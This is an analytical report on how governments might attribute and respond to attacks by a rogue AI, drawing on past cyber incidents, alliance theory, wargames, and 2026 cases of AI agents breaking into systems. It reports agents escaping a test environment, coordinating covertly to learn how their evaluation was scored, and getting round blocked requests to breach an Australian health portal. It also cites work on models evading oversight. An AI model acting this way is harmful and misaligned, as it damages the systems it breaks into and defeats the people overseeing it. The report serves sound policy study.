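In late April 2007, Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, which angered Moscow and many ethnic Russians in Estonia. Over the next three weeks, hijacked computers around the world flooded Estonian government, bank and media websites with traffic until many stopped working. The government publicly accused Russia of the attacks and later only partly withdrew the accusation.

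On 1 May Foreign Minister Urmas Paet said investigators had traced attacks to specific computers and people in Russian government agencies, including the presidential administration. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study by the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, notes that hackers had most likely hijacked those computers too. The Kremlin denied involvement and pointed out that attackers can fake internet addresses.

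Later that month, Defence Minister Jaak Aaviksoo conceded that there was not enough evidence of a Russian government role, though he still thought one was possible, according to CBS News' *Estonia Blames Russia For Cyberattacks*. In June, the prime minister and the justice minister still insisted that attacks had come from Kremlin computers, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian PM, justice minister insist that cyber attacks came from Kremlin computers* (2007). On 5 September, four months after Paet's accusation, Aaviksoo said that Estonia had "no solid evidence" of Russian government involvement. *Prank or terrorism?* (Alas, 2007) reports that he described the attacks as government tolerated, if not government sponsored.

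Estonia may still have been right to suspect Moscow. The NATO centre thinks the second wave of attacks was probably planned and professionally organised. It reports that the attacks involved computers in 175 jurisdictions, and that only Russia refused to help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Estonian denial of service incident* still lists Russia as the suspected sponsor. But the ministers were wrong to treat the location of some computers as proof of who was in charge.

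### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

In May 2021, criminals infected the network of the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down its 5,500-mile pipeline, and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol.

Biden did not accuse the Russian government. In *Remarks on the National Economy and an Exchange With Reporters* (2021), three days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, he said US intelligence had no evidence of Russian involvement, but that the attackers' ransomware was in Russia and the Russians had "some responsibility to deal with this". In *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021), three days after that, he said he did not believe the Russian government was involved, but had strong reason to think the criminals lived in Russia. When a reporter then asked whether he was confident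 that Putin was not involved, Biden replied that he was relying on the FBI's report.

Washington had therefore cleared Russia of the attack but still held that it had a duty to act. An analyst told Fortune (2021) that he doubted Moscow sponsored ransomware gangs but that it was "definitely looking the other way". If so, the attack would count as state-ignored on Healey's spectrum. Biden also called for an international standard under which governments would act against such crime when they knew of it on their territory.

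The US response to the Colonial Pipeline attack is evidence that a government can suspect an attack came from a state's territory without suspecting that state's leaders. But the Americans had advantages that State C would lack. Ransomware was a familiar crime, and the demand for money indicated a motive. A rogue AI might make no demand, and an attack on its chosen target might make sense only as an act of war.

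### The missile at Przewodów, 2022

The best evidence that leaders can resist a first suspicion comes from Poland. On 15 November 2022, as Russia fired about 100 missiles at Ukraine, an explosion killed two people at a grain facility in Przewodów, a village near the Ukrainian border. A deliberate Russian strike there would have been an attack on a NATO member.

Suspicion first fell on Russia. A senior US intelligence official told the Associated Press that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, according to CHEK News. DW's *Biden says 'unlikely' missile fired from Russia* (2022) reports that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke of a Russian missile attack on collective security, and that Latvia's defence minister condemned a "criminal Russian regime". Poland raised the readiness of some military units and summoned the Russian ambassador.

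But the Polish government said only that the missile was Russian-made. President Andrzej Duda added that Poland had no conclusive evidence of who had fired it, and the prime minister asked Poles to stay calm. Within hours Biden said the missile's trajectory made it unlikely that it had come from Russia, and he promised to find out exactly what had happened, as Michigan Public's *Biden says it's 'unlikely' that missile that hit Poland was fired from* (2022) reported. The next day Duda said there was no sign of a Russian launch and that Ukrainian air defences had very probably fired the missile, an old Soviet-made S-300, according to RFE/RL's *Biden Disputes Ukrainian Leader's Comments That Missiles That Landed In Poland Weren't*.

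The Poles treated who built the missile and who fired it as separate questions. State C would need to do the same with State A's model, but this would be harder because allies can reconstruct a missile's path, while an AI can move through computers in many countries. Officials in 2022 also had a plausible innocent explanation, since Ukraine was shooting at incoming missiles that afternoon. And they could wait a day because the explosion was over by the time they heard of it, whereas State C would still be without power.

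Pressure to name Russia continued after the investigation. Zelensky still denied that the missile was Ukrainian. Duda later claimed Ukraine had pressed Warsaw to blame Russia, according to the partisan Hungarian Conservative's *Poland's Ex-President Duda Exposes How Ukraine Tries to Pull Allies into War*. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, accepted that the missile was probably Ukrainian but said Russia bore "ultimate responsibility" because Ukraine was defending itself against a Russian barrage.

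### Suspicions that governments keep private

Governments often decline to name a state they suspect. On 23 May 2007, after Estonia's ministers had accused Russia of cyberattacks, a NATO spokesman said that such attacks were very hard to trace and that he could not comment on their origin. That September, Estonia's defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, retreated from the accusation but mentioned an "indirect link" to Russia that Estonia was not willing to elaborate on. Officials may lack proof, want to protect their sources, or fear that a public accusation would oblige them to retaliate.

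Public accusations are a poor guide to how often governments suspect each other. Silence keeps a crisis calmer but makes a mistaken suspicion harder to correct. If State C quietly cuts its links with State A and readies its forces, State A may not know it has an accusation to answer.

### Treating a company as its country

Suspicion of State A would also depend on whether State C regards State A's AI companies as independent. The United States already links Chinese AI developers to their government. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, a common technique that can break a company's terms of service. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using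 it to copy abilities from leading American models, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Saying that Beijing knew about the copying is a much weaker charge than saying it directed the copying. If the agencies are right and the government did nothing, Beijing would count as "state-ignored" on Healey's spectrum. The charge still went further than OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier in the year, when they accused Chinese firms of distillation, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to an article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal, the copying would be a concern even if no official ordered it, because China's policy of military-civil fusion, which links private technology to the armed forces, could carry the copied abilities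 into military and intelligence systems.

Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and credited China's progress in AI to its own self-reliance (China Daily, *China slams US allegations on AI distillation*, 2026). She spoke for China's AI industry as a whole. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of the Chinese as a whole when he said, on the day of the advisory, that "the Chinese distill our models" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

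A government could know for months that a company was deliberately copying a model to save money, but if a company lost control of an AI, even the company might not know for the first few hours. If one of the six companies reported such an accident, US officials would hear about it from a firm that their own agencies had accused of deception, and they might well assume that Beijing had known all along.

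## Would states act against the AI or against the country behind it?

A government that suspects the builder state still has to choose whom to act against. In the invented case, State C could mobilise against State A or work with it to shut down the AI. International relations scholars have long debated which threats make states join forces, and their theories give some idea of when each choice is likely. More direct evidence comes from crisis exercises, especially four that RAND ran in 2025, in which players wanted opposite policies towards China depending on who they thought had attacked.

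### Balance of power and balance of threat

Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will ally against the strongest state. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave its best-known modern version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no world government to protect them, so each worries about what the strongest could do to it. Waltz wrote that secondary states that are free to choose "flock to the weaker side; for it is the stronger side ...", provided the weaker side can become strong enough to deter an attack. Joining the stronger side is called bandwagoning.

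Power alone cannot explain the alliances of the two world wars, as Stephen Walt argued in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988). In the first war, Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9 per cent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 per cent for Germany and Austria. In the second, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent about 4.5 times as much on defence as Germany. A country balancing against the stronger side should have joined Germany. Walt argued that countries allied against Germany because its aggressive actions made it more dangerous than its stronger opponents.

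Walt's balance-of-threat theory predicts that states will ally against whichever state threatens them most. The threat depends on four factors. According to the encyclopedia article *Balance of threat*, aggregate power covers a state's size, population and economy. Geographic proximity matters because a nearby state can usually do more harm than a distant one. Offensive capability is the means to attack others, and perceived intentions are what other governments believe the state wants to do.

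Walt tested the theory on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. After the Second World War, Iran sought American help against the Soviet Union, although the United States was much stronger, with about 40 per cent of the world's output in 1950 compared with the Soviet Union's 13.5 per cent. But the Soviet Union was next door and had kept troops in Iran after the Americans and British had withdrawn theirs.

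### How the AI and its builder compare

Defence planners have little practice at ranking non-human threats. Generous and colleagues describe a powerful rogue AI as a new class of threat actor overlooked by security doctrine, which concentrates on people, whether or not they work for a state. State C's officials can still apply Walt's four factors to both the AI and State A.

| Factor | The rogue AI | State A | Which looks more threatening |
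|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate power | The computers, accounts and money it has acquired | Population, economy, armed forces and AI industry | State A, unless the AI spreads very widely |
| Proximity | Already inside State C's networks | Depends on where State A is | The AI, unless State A is a hostile neighbour |
| Offensive capability | Has blacked out the grid, and nobody knows what else it can do | Weapons, hackers and probably other copies of the same model | State A at first, but the AI if it keeps damaging new systems |
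| Perceived intentions | Very hard to read | Judged by State A's record and by whether it helps | Depends on how State A behaves |

State A starts with far more aggregate power than the AI. The AI could narrow the gap by copying itself, and Generous and colleagues cite research in which large models showed some potential to copy out their own parameters, set up cloud servers and evade oversight. In RAND's exercise, the rogue agents also took over factories, which would give them a little of the industrial strength that Walt counts as part of aggregate power.

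The AI's and State A's scores for offensive capability are linked. State A could perhaps do on purpose whatever the AI did to the power grid, because its company has the model. The blackout therefore makes State A look more dangerous even if State C is certain that nobody ordered it. This would be less true of an open-weight model, which State C and all of State A's other rivals could download too.

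Intentions are the hardest factor to apply. Bollinger and colleagues caution that AI systems do not have intentions in the way humans do, and argue that a rogue AI fits none of the usual categories of attacker, such as states, criminals and hacktivists. State C's officials can watch what the AI does, but it has no speeches or military doctrine for them to interpret. State A has both, and it can also change what State C believes within hours by sending engineers or refusing to answer questions. Walt thought governments eventually correct their mistakes about intentions, as they did once events had made Hitler's aims clear, but that correction took years.

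Suppose State A is a friendly country on another continent. Although State A is more powerful than the AI, it is far away and State C does not expect it to attack, so the AI looks like the greater threat. If State A were instead a hostile neighbour with troops near the border, the same blackout would look like the start of an invasion, and the AI would look like one of State A's weapons. State A's distance and troop positions don't show who caused the blackout, though a record of hostility is some evidence. Two victims of the same rogue AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions about it because they have different locations and enemies.

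Walt gave no formula for combining the four factors and admitted that measuring a balance of threats would be difficult. He also built the theory to explain alliances that states form over months or years, so it is a better guide to what State C's leaders will fear than to what they will do in the next few days.

### The argument that a common enemy would unite states

In 1987 US President Ronald Reagan told the United Nations that the world's differences would quickly vanish if it faced an alien threat. In *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Brit asks whether an AI with goals of its own is that threat. Several people with more influence over governments have argued similarly. The Swiss diplomat Thomas Greminger writes in Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that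 no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that this shared instinct for self-preservation may make cooperation possible where formal regulation has failed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) lists rivals who fought on the same side against a greater danger. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade-long civil war to resist Japan. The United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. MIRI argues that if a rogue AI were as dangerous as these enemies, the United States and China would have to set aside their rivalry.

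These precedents are good evidence that countries that hate each other can still become allies, but they are weaker evidence about the blackout, because the allies in each case knew who their enemy was. MIRI concedes that people could object that the AI threat is not clear or external, and expects it to become clearer with time. State C may not have time to wait for that. MIRI is also arguing for a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Governments could negotiate such a coalition before any attack, so they would not have to blame anyone for one.

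Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, said in Shanghai in July 2025 that no country wants AI to dominate humanity, so governments could work together to prevent it, much as the Soviet Union and the United States cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. But according to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, he thought they were unlikely to cooperate on offensive uses of AI such as cyberattacks. A rogue AI breaking into a power grid is a threat governments could unite against, but it looks like a cyberattack by a state. State C would have to determine, at least roughly, who was responsible before the common-enemy argument could apply.

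### The argument that rivals would treat the AI as a weapon

The opposite view is that State C would act against State A because a dangerous AI is a threat from the state that built it, whether or not that state controls it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which introduces a proposed "Superintelligence Strategy" for the United States, comes close to this view. It describes a scenario in which Beijing is about to build superintelligence first. US national security would be in grave danger whether or not Beijing could keep control of the system, and Washington might rationally threaten to sabotage China's AI data centres.

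*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) similarly assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. It warns that, if these assumptions hold, a race to build superintelligence makes both a war between great powers and a loss of control more likely. If an AI escaped during such a race and harmed another state, that state would already have reasons to fear the AI's builder.

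Governments might act on that fear even if it were mistaken. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a rival's AI can do, whether or not they are right. A leader who thinks a rival is close to being able to disarm them might attack first. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, in which players who thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

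These writers all discuss a rival's AI project and its power rather than the aftermath of an accident, but their reasoning still applies to an accident. A government that would sabotage a foreign laboratory because its AI might escape is unlikely to think that nobody is responsible for an AI that has escaped. Acting against the laboratory could also seem to solve the problems of both the accident and the rival's project, by stopping the company that released this AI from building the next.

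Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a victim would retaliate severely. James Fearon argues in the same collection that advanced AI will probably not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, so even a state with a huge advantage in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If State A has nuclear weapons, State C has good reason to limit itself to sanctions, sabotage or higher military readiness, whatever it believes about the blackout. A builder state with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies would be in more danger from a false accusation.

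### Cooperation and rivalry in sequence

States might also act against the AI first and then against the country behind it. MIRI observes that coalitions last only as long as the threat, and that their members often turn their attention to the aftermath while still fighting. China's Nationalists and Communists formed an uneasy front against Japan, then resumed their civil war after Japan surrendered. State C could similarly accept State A's help to stop the AI, then demand compensation or build up its forces against State A.

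Mobilising against State A first and asking for its help later is more dangerous than the reverse, but it is also the more natural order when State C has misattributed the attack. By the time State C learns that the AI was rogue and asks for help, the AI has had days to spread, and there may be nobody in State A willing to cooperate. If State C cooperates first, it can still accuse State A afterwards.

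States seem more likely to combine action against the AI with action against the country behind it than to choose only one. Governments rarely stop watching a rival because they need its help, and the wartime allies in MIRI's list were deeply suspicious of each other. The combination could still take different forms, and which policy comes first depends mostly on what officials believe in the first few days.

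A few states might side with the AI or shelter it. MIRI expects the promise of unlimited wealth and power to attract some powerful actors more than the risk frightens them. According to Walt's theory, very weak states are more likely to bandwagon, so a poor government might leave the AI's computers running if it feared the AI or benefited from it. Other governments could also think a host is protecting the computers when it actually lacks the skill to find them. That possible mistake is one reason to take Brit's worry about weaker countries seriously, since a coalition of great powers might have little patience with a small host state.

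### When mobilising is worth the risk

The earlier test for suspicion, based on Jervis's argument, also applies to State C's choice between cooperating and mobilising. Let *p* be the probability that State A's government ordered the attack. Let *a* be State C's loss from cooperating if State A is guilty, and *b* its loss from mobilising if State A is innocent, each compared with making the right choice. The expected loss is *p* × *a* from cooperating and (1 − *p*) × *b* from mobilising, so State C should mobilise when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*).

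Suppose *a* is 90, because a guilty State A would learn State C's defences and could strike again. Suppose *b* is 60, because State C would lose the help of State A's engineers and risk an unnecessary war. The threshold is then 60 / 150, or 0.4. The table compares this threshold with the probability that State C's analysts assigned to State A's guilt before and after they learned of the damage to State A's own systems.

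| Probability that State A is guilty | Expected cost of cooperating | Expected cost of mobilising | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 54 | 24 | Mobilise |
| 0.4 | 36 | 36 | Either |
| 0.2 | 18 | 48 | Cooperate |

One piece of evidence therefore reverses the decision, and a change in the harm a mistake would do can reverse it too. If the AI has begun to spread through hospitals and factories, mobilising against an innocent State A becomes much worse, because State C badly needs State A's engineers. If that raises *b* to 210, the threshold rises to 0.7. State C should then cooperate with State A even at a probability of 0.6, although few leaders would find it easy to explain in public why they were cooperating with a government they thought had probably attacked them.

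Walt's factors affect both costs. A powerful, nearby and hostile State A raises *a*, and a fast-spreading AI raises *b*. Neither necessarily changes the probability that State A is guilty, but officials who fear State A may find it hard to judge that probability separately from the costs.

In the same example, if State C could learn the truth before acting, it would always choose correctly and avoid the expected loss from the better of its two choices. That loss is 18 at a probability of 0.2, 36 at 0.4, and 24 at 0.6. Investigators are therefore most valuable when officials are undecided, and State C should wait for an answer only if the loss from delay is smaller than the loss the answer would avoid.

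The rule assumes that states can choose only one of the two policies, and it ignores how State A would respond to each. The cases in which State A is innocent also include an attack by a third party, where its help might be less valuable than against a rogue AI. Nobody can measure the harm of a war on the same scale as the loss of some engineers' advice. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reason similarly when they argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst loss of control should compel governments to treat it as a security priority.

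### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested a version of this choice on people who might have to make it. Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present.

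Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while the third group had one official among its 12 players. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior political appointees. RAND invited current officials from the departments of defence, state, the treasury and commerce, and from the intelligence agencies.

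In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on the United States. It hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. The players had to advise the president without being told who was responsible.

Every group discussed who was likely to have carried out the attack, and the report lists possible Chinese involvement as part of its first key issue. Players said an attack by China would be an act of war and would require an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from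 spreading. The players judged this response incompatible with the response to an attack by China.

Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. This suggests that a government may act even when it is unsure. A rogue AI that kept damaging new systems would increase the pressure to act before investigators had established that it was rogue.

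The second turn was set a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate and had no known motives. All four groups now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any such crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat and could coordinate. Players in one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would also need a secure way to talk.

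All the groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also asked to understand the AI's motives and psychology better so they could try to communicate with it. In Walt's terms, they were trying to establish its intentions.

The players still worried about other states, and asked for ways to deter China and others from taking advantage of the United States while it dealt with the attack. These measures are milder than mobilising around Taiwan, and they suggest that cooperation and rivalry may be more compatible in practice than the players said. Nobody played China, so the game did not test how Beijing would tell such deterrence from preparation for an attack.

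The players used the term "no-regret" for responses that made sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres, hardening military command and communications systems, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles. State C could take most of these steps too, though a foreign government might still read extra protection for military communications as a sign of war. The players doubted that the United States could carry out some of the measures, because officials did not know which systems were most at risk or how to shut them down selectively.

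They also wanted a quick way to find out who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate. Many noted that most people with the right skills work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with AI laboratories. In a real case, one of those laboratories might have built the AI.

The exercise is good evidence that experienced people think the right response depends on attribution, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave. No comparison group received different information, and RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs. RAND also invited people partly for their interest in AI, so they may find a rogue AI easier to believe in than an average minister would. The report describes what players discussed but doesn't count how many favoured each response.

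The most important limitation is that the second briefing named the culprit, so no player had to decide whether to believe an uncertain finding or a Chinese denial. The same briefing also revealed that the AI was spreading worldwide, which made the danger far greater. The players might have wanted China's help because China was innocent, because the AI was so dangerous, or both. RAND could separate these explanations by giving some groups the attribution without the worldwide spread. It has proposed future runs in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which would at least show whether faster answers change their decisions.

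### What other exercises add

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington in April 2025 that came closer to real uncertainty. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference then appeared, along with the possibility that China had developed human-level AI. Participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that no plan or manual existed for any of these contingencies. The institute's account does not report whom the teams blamed or what they decided, so the exercise shows only that researchers can simulate the problem.

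Canadian officials have considered a more cooperative response to a rogue AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a March 2025 meeting in Ottawa where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible futures. The proposed response to a rogue superintelligence was international cooperation to prevent anyone from developing one, while the response to a contest between states that each controlled a superintelligence was cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict. These were separate scenarios, but State C has to act without knowing which one it is in.

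European officials have rehearsed a situation closer to State A's. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 players. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT to carry out cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded the model's developer, and acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a national asset. The players depended on the company's own account of its model's risks, and they debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries. If a builder state hesitates this much over criminal misuse, a foreign victim could easily mistake its hesitation for guilt.

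The choice between acting against an AI and acting against the people behind it has also come up in biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus was accidentally released and caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. One of the main issues was whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors. In this case, at least, governments could do both, because restricting a model does not require officials to mobilise against a country whose help they need.

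Many officials are rehearsing for attacks in which the culprit is known. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of the US Congress on AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan, according to *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In another CSIS game, described in *Red Kraken*, China attacked American transport systems and disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days. These exercises are useful preparation for a real Chinese attack, but officials who have practised only that case may be too quick to blame China when an AI that nobody ordered to attack shuts down a port.

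*Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes a game about a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and about what investigators could prove afterwards. Its seven roles include the laboratory, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents, but no foreign government, so no player has to decide whether the United States has attacked their country. Cory Alpert raised that possibility for a general audience in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), where he asked what would happen if an AI started a war that no one wanted.

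## What did governments do when foreign AI agents entered their systems in 2026?

In 2026 governments faced their first real cases of foreign AI agents breaking into computer systems without anyone ordering an attack. They publicly blamed companies. Australia complained to the US developer OpenAI after one of its agents got into a government health website, and China's Ministry of State Security described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents as a safety problem. But these were easy cases because the harm was small and OpenAI admitted responsibility for the most serious ones.

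The table covers the five best-documented incidents, all of which involved agents known or suspected to be OpenAI's.

| System | Date of the activity | Who first noticed | What identified the developer | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a US platform for developers | July | Hugging Face | OpenAI came forward on 21 July | A US senator and the state of California pursued OpenAI |
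| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, in an August review | OpenAI's email of 10 September | Australia blamed OpenAI |
| US Department of Education website | 17 June | Outside researchers | A label beginning "oai" in thousands of requests | The department reported no impact |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Outside researchers | Nothing conclusive | Canada saw no sign of a compromise |
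| DseWiki, a German programmers' site | May and June | Outside researchers, in late August | The agents' own posts, then OpenAI's admission | China's Ministry of State Security faulted the companies involved |

### Hugging Face and the unidentified agent

Hugging Face, based in New York, announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems. It did not yet know where the attack had come from, but wrote that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported that the company suspected the agent was acting on its own. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its most capable models had left a testing environment and carried out the attack.

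For those five days Hugging Face was in roughly State C's position. It had recognised the attacker as an AI but did not know whose it was or what anyone had asked it to do. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and named no suspect. Its guess turned out to be right, though it could hardly have proved this from its own logs.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the agents' motives. It found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

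A victim who knew none of this would have seen hundreds of attackers working together against one target, which looks like a well-run state operation. Signs of planning were taken as evidence against Russia in the Estonian case of 2007. Jervis warned that leaders imagine more coordination than exists, but the coordination at Hugging Face was real, and no government was behind it. Investigators should therefore treat coordination as weaker evidence of state involvement than it used to be.

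Both companies are American, so the official reaction was domestic. Two days after OpenAI's admission, The National (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office had not answered its questions. Senator Richard Blumenthal later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for records of the agents' operations, according to the senator's office (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*). The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

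Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of an AI "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model. Neither Blumenthal nor California accepted "rogue" as an excuse. A foreign victim might be even more wary of that excuse, since a guilty government could use it too.

### The Australian health website

On 18 June an OpenAI research team was using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. When websites blocked some of the agent's requests, it looked for other ways to get the figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it read public and non-public files and wrote to the server. OpenAI said its models had been looking for answers to questions in an internal evaluation,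 according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026).

Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI reviewed billions of past test and training runs and had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

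Staff at the agency found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The news did not reach the prime minister's office and the country's main cyber and AI safety bodies until nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they did.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in on 24 September, Australian time, while he was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. According to the transcript, Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he had spoken to OpenAI's Sam Altman that day to express Australia's "extreme concern". He complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government and that emailing a public mailbox was unacceptable. Albanese had already traced the break-in to OpenAI's research team when a reporter asked whether the AI had started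 it itself or a state was behind it.

In his opening statement, he made no complaint against the US government. He announced an urgent review, a referral to a parliamentary committee, and a request for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the police should investigate. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, also called the delay "utterly unacceptable" but described the impact as "relatively minor" because the agent had seen only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data.

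Australia directed its complaint at the company, but it also asked governments in general for rules on AI. In his UN speech the next day, Albanese urged countries to put aside their differences and deal with problems such as AI together, according to AAP's *‘Only do it together’* (2026). Australia was also one of more than 20 countries that signed a joint statement calling for global AI standards and human control. AAP's *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) reports that US President Donald Trump used his own UN speech to attack calls for slowing AI down.

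OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose and respond to such incidents. It also promised an Australian task force, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that the company later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short".

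In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could heavily penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. It also accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One is to create a crime of "failure to prevent" for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Another is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). These measures apply to companies, and Australia responded much as it might have to an industrial accident caused by a foreign firm.

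Australia's response is good evidence of how a government treats a known accident. It offers little evidence about misattribution, because Australia learned who was responsible from the first message it received about the break-in. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intruder, according to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026).

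If those systems had caught it in June, analysts would have seen an unknown intruder try one health agency, move on to another and leave a file on a government server. They could reasonably have suspected a spy looking for a way into medical records, and they would have had almost three months to act on that suspicion before OpenAI's email arrived.

### Failed attempts on American and Canadian sites

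Transluce, an AI research organisation, found more cases by searching public records of web traffic. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude hacking attempts that both failed. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, one of which was an attempt to get around its normal filters. The requests matched a question about school counsellors and racial harassment in four southern states, which came from a published test of web research.

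More than 10,000 of the requests had a label beginning with "oai", which points to OpenAI. The test is Google's, but other developers can use it, so the question does not show whose agents were trying to answer it.

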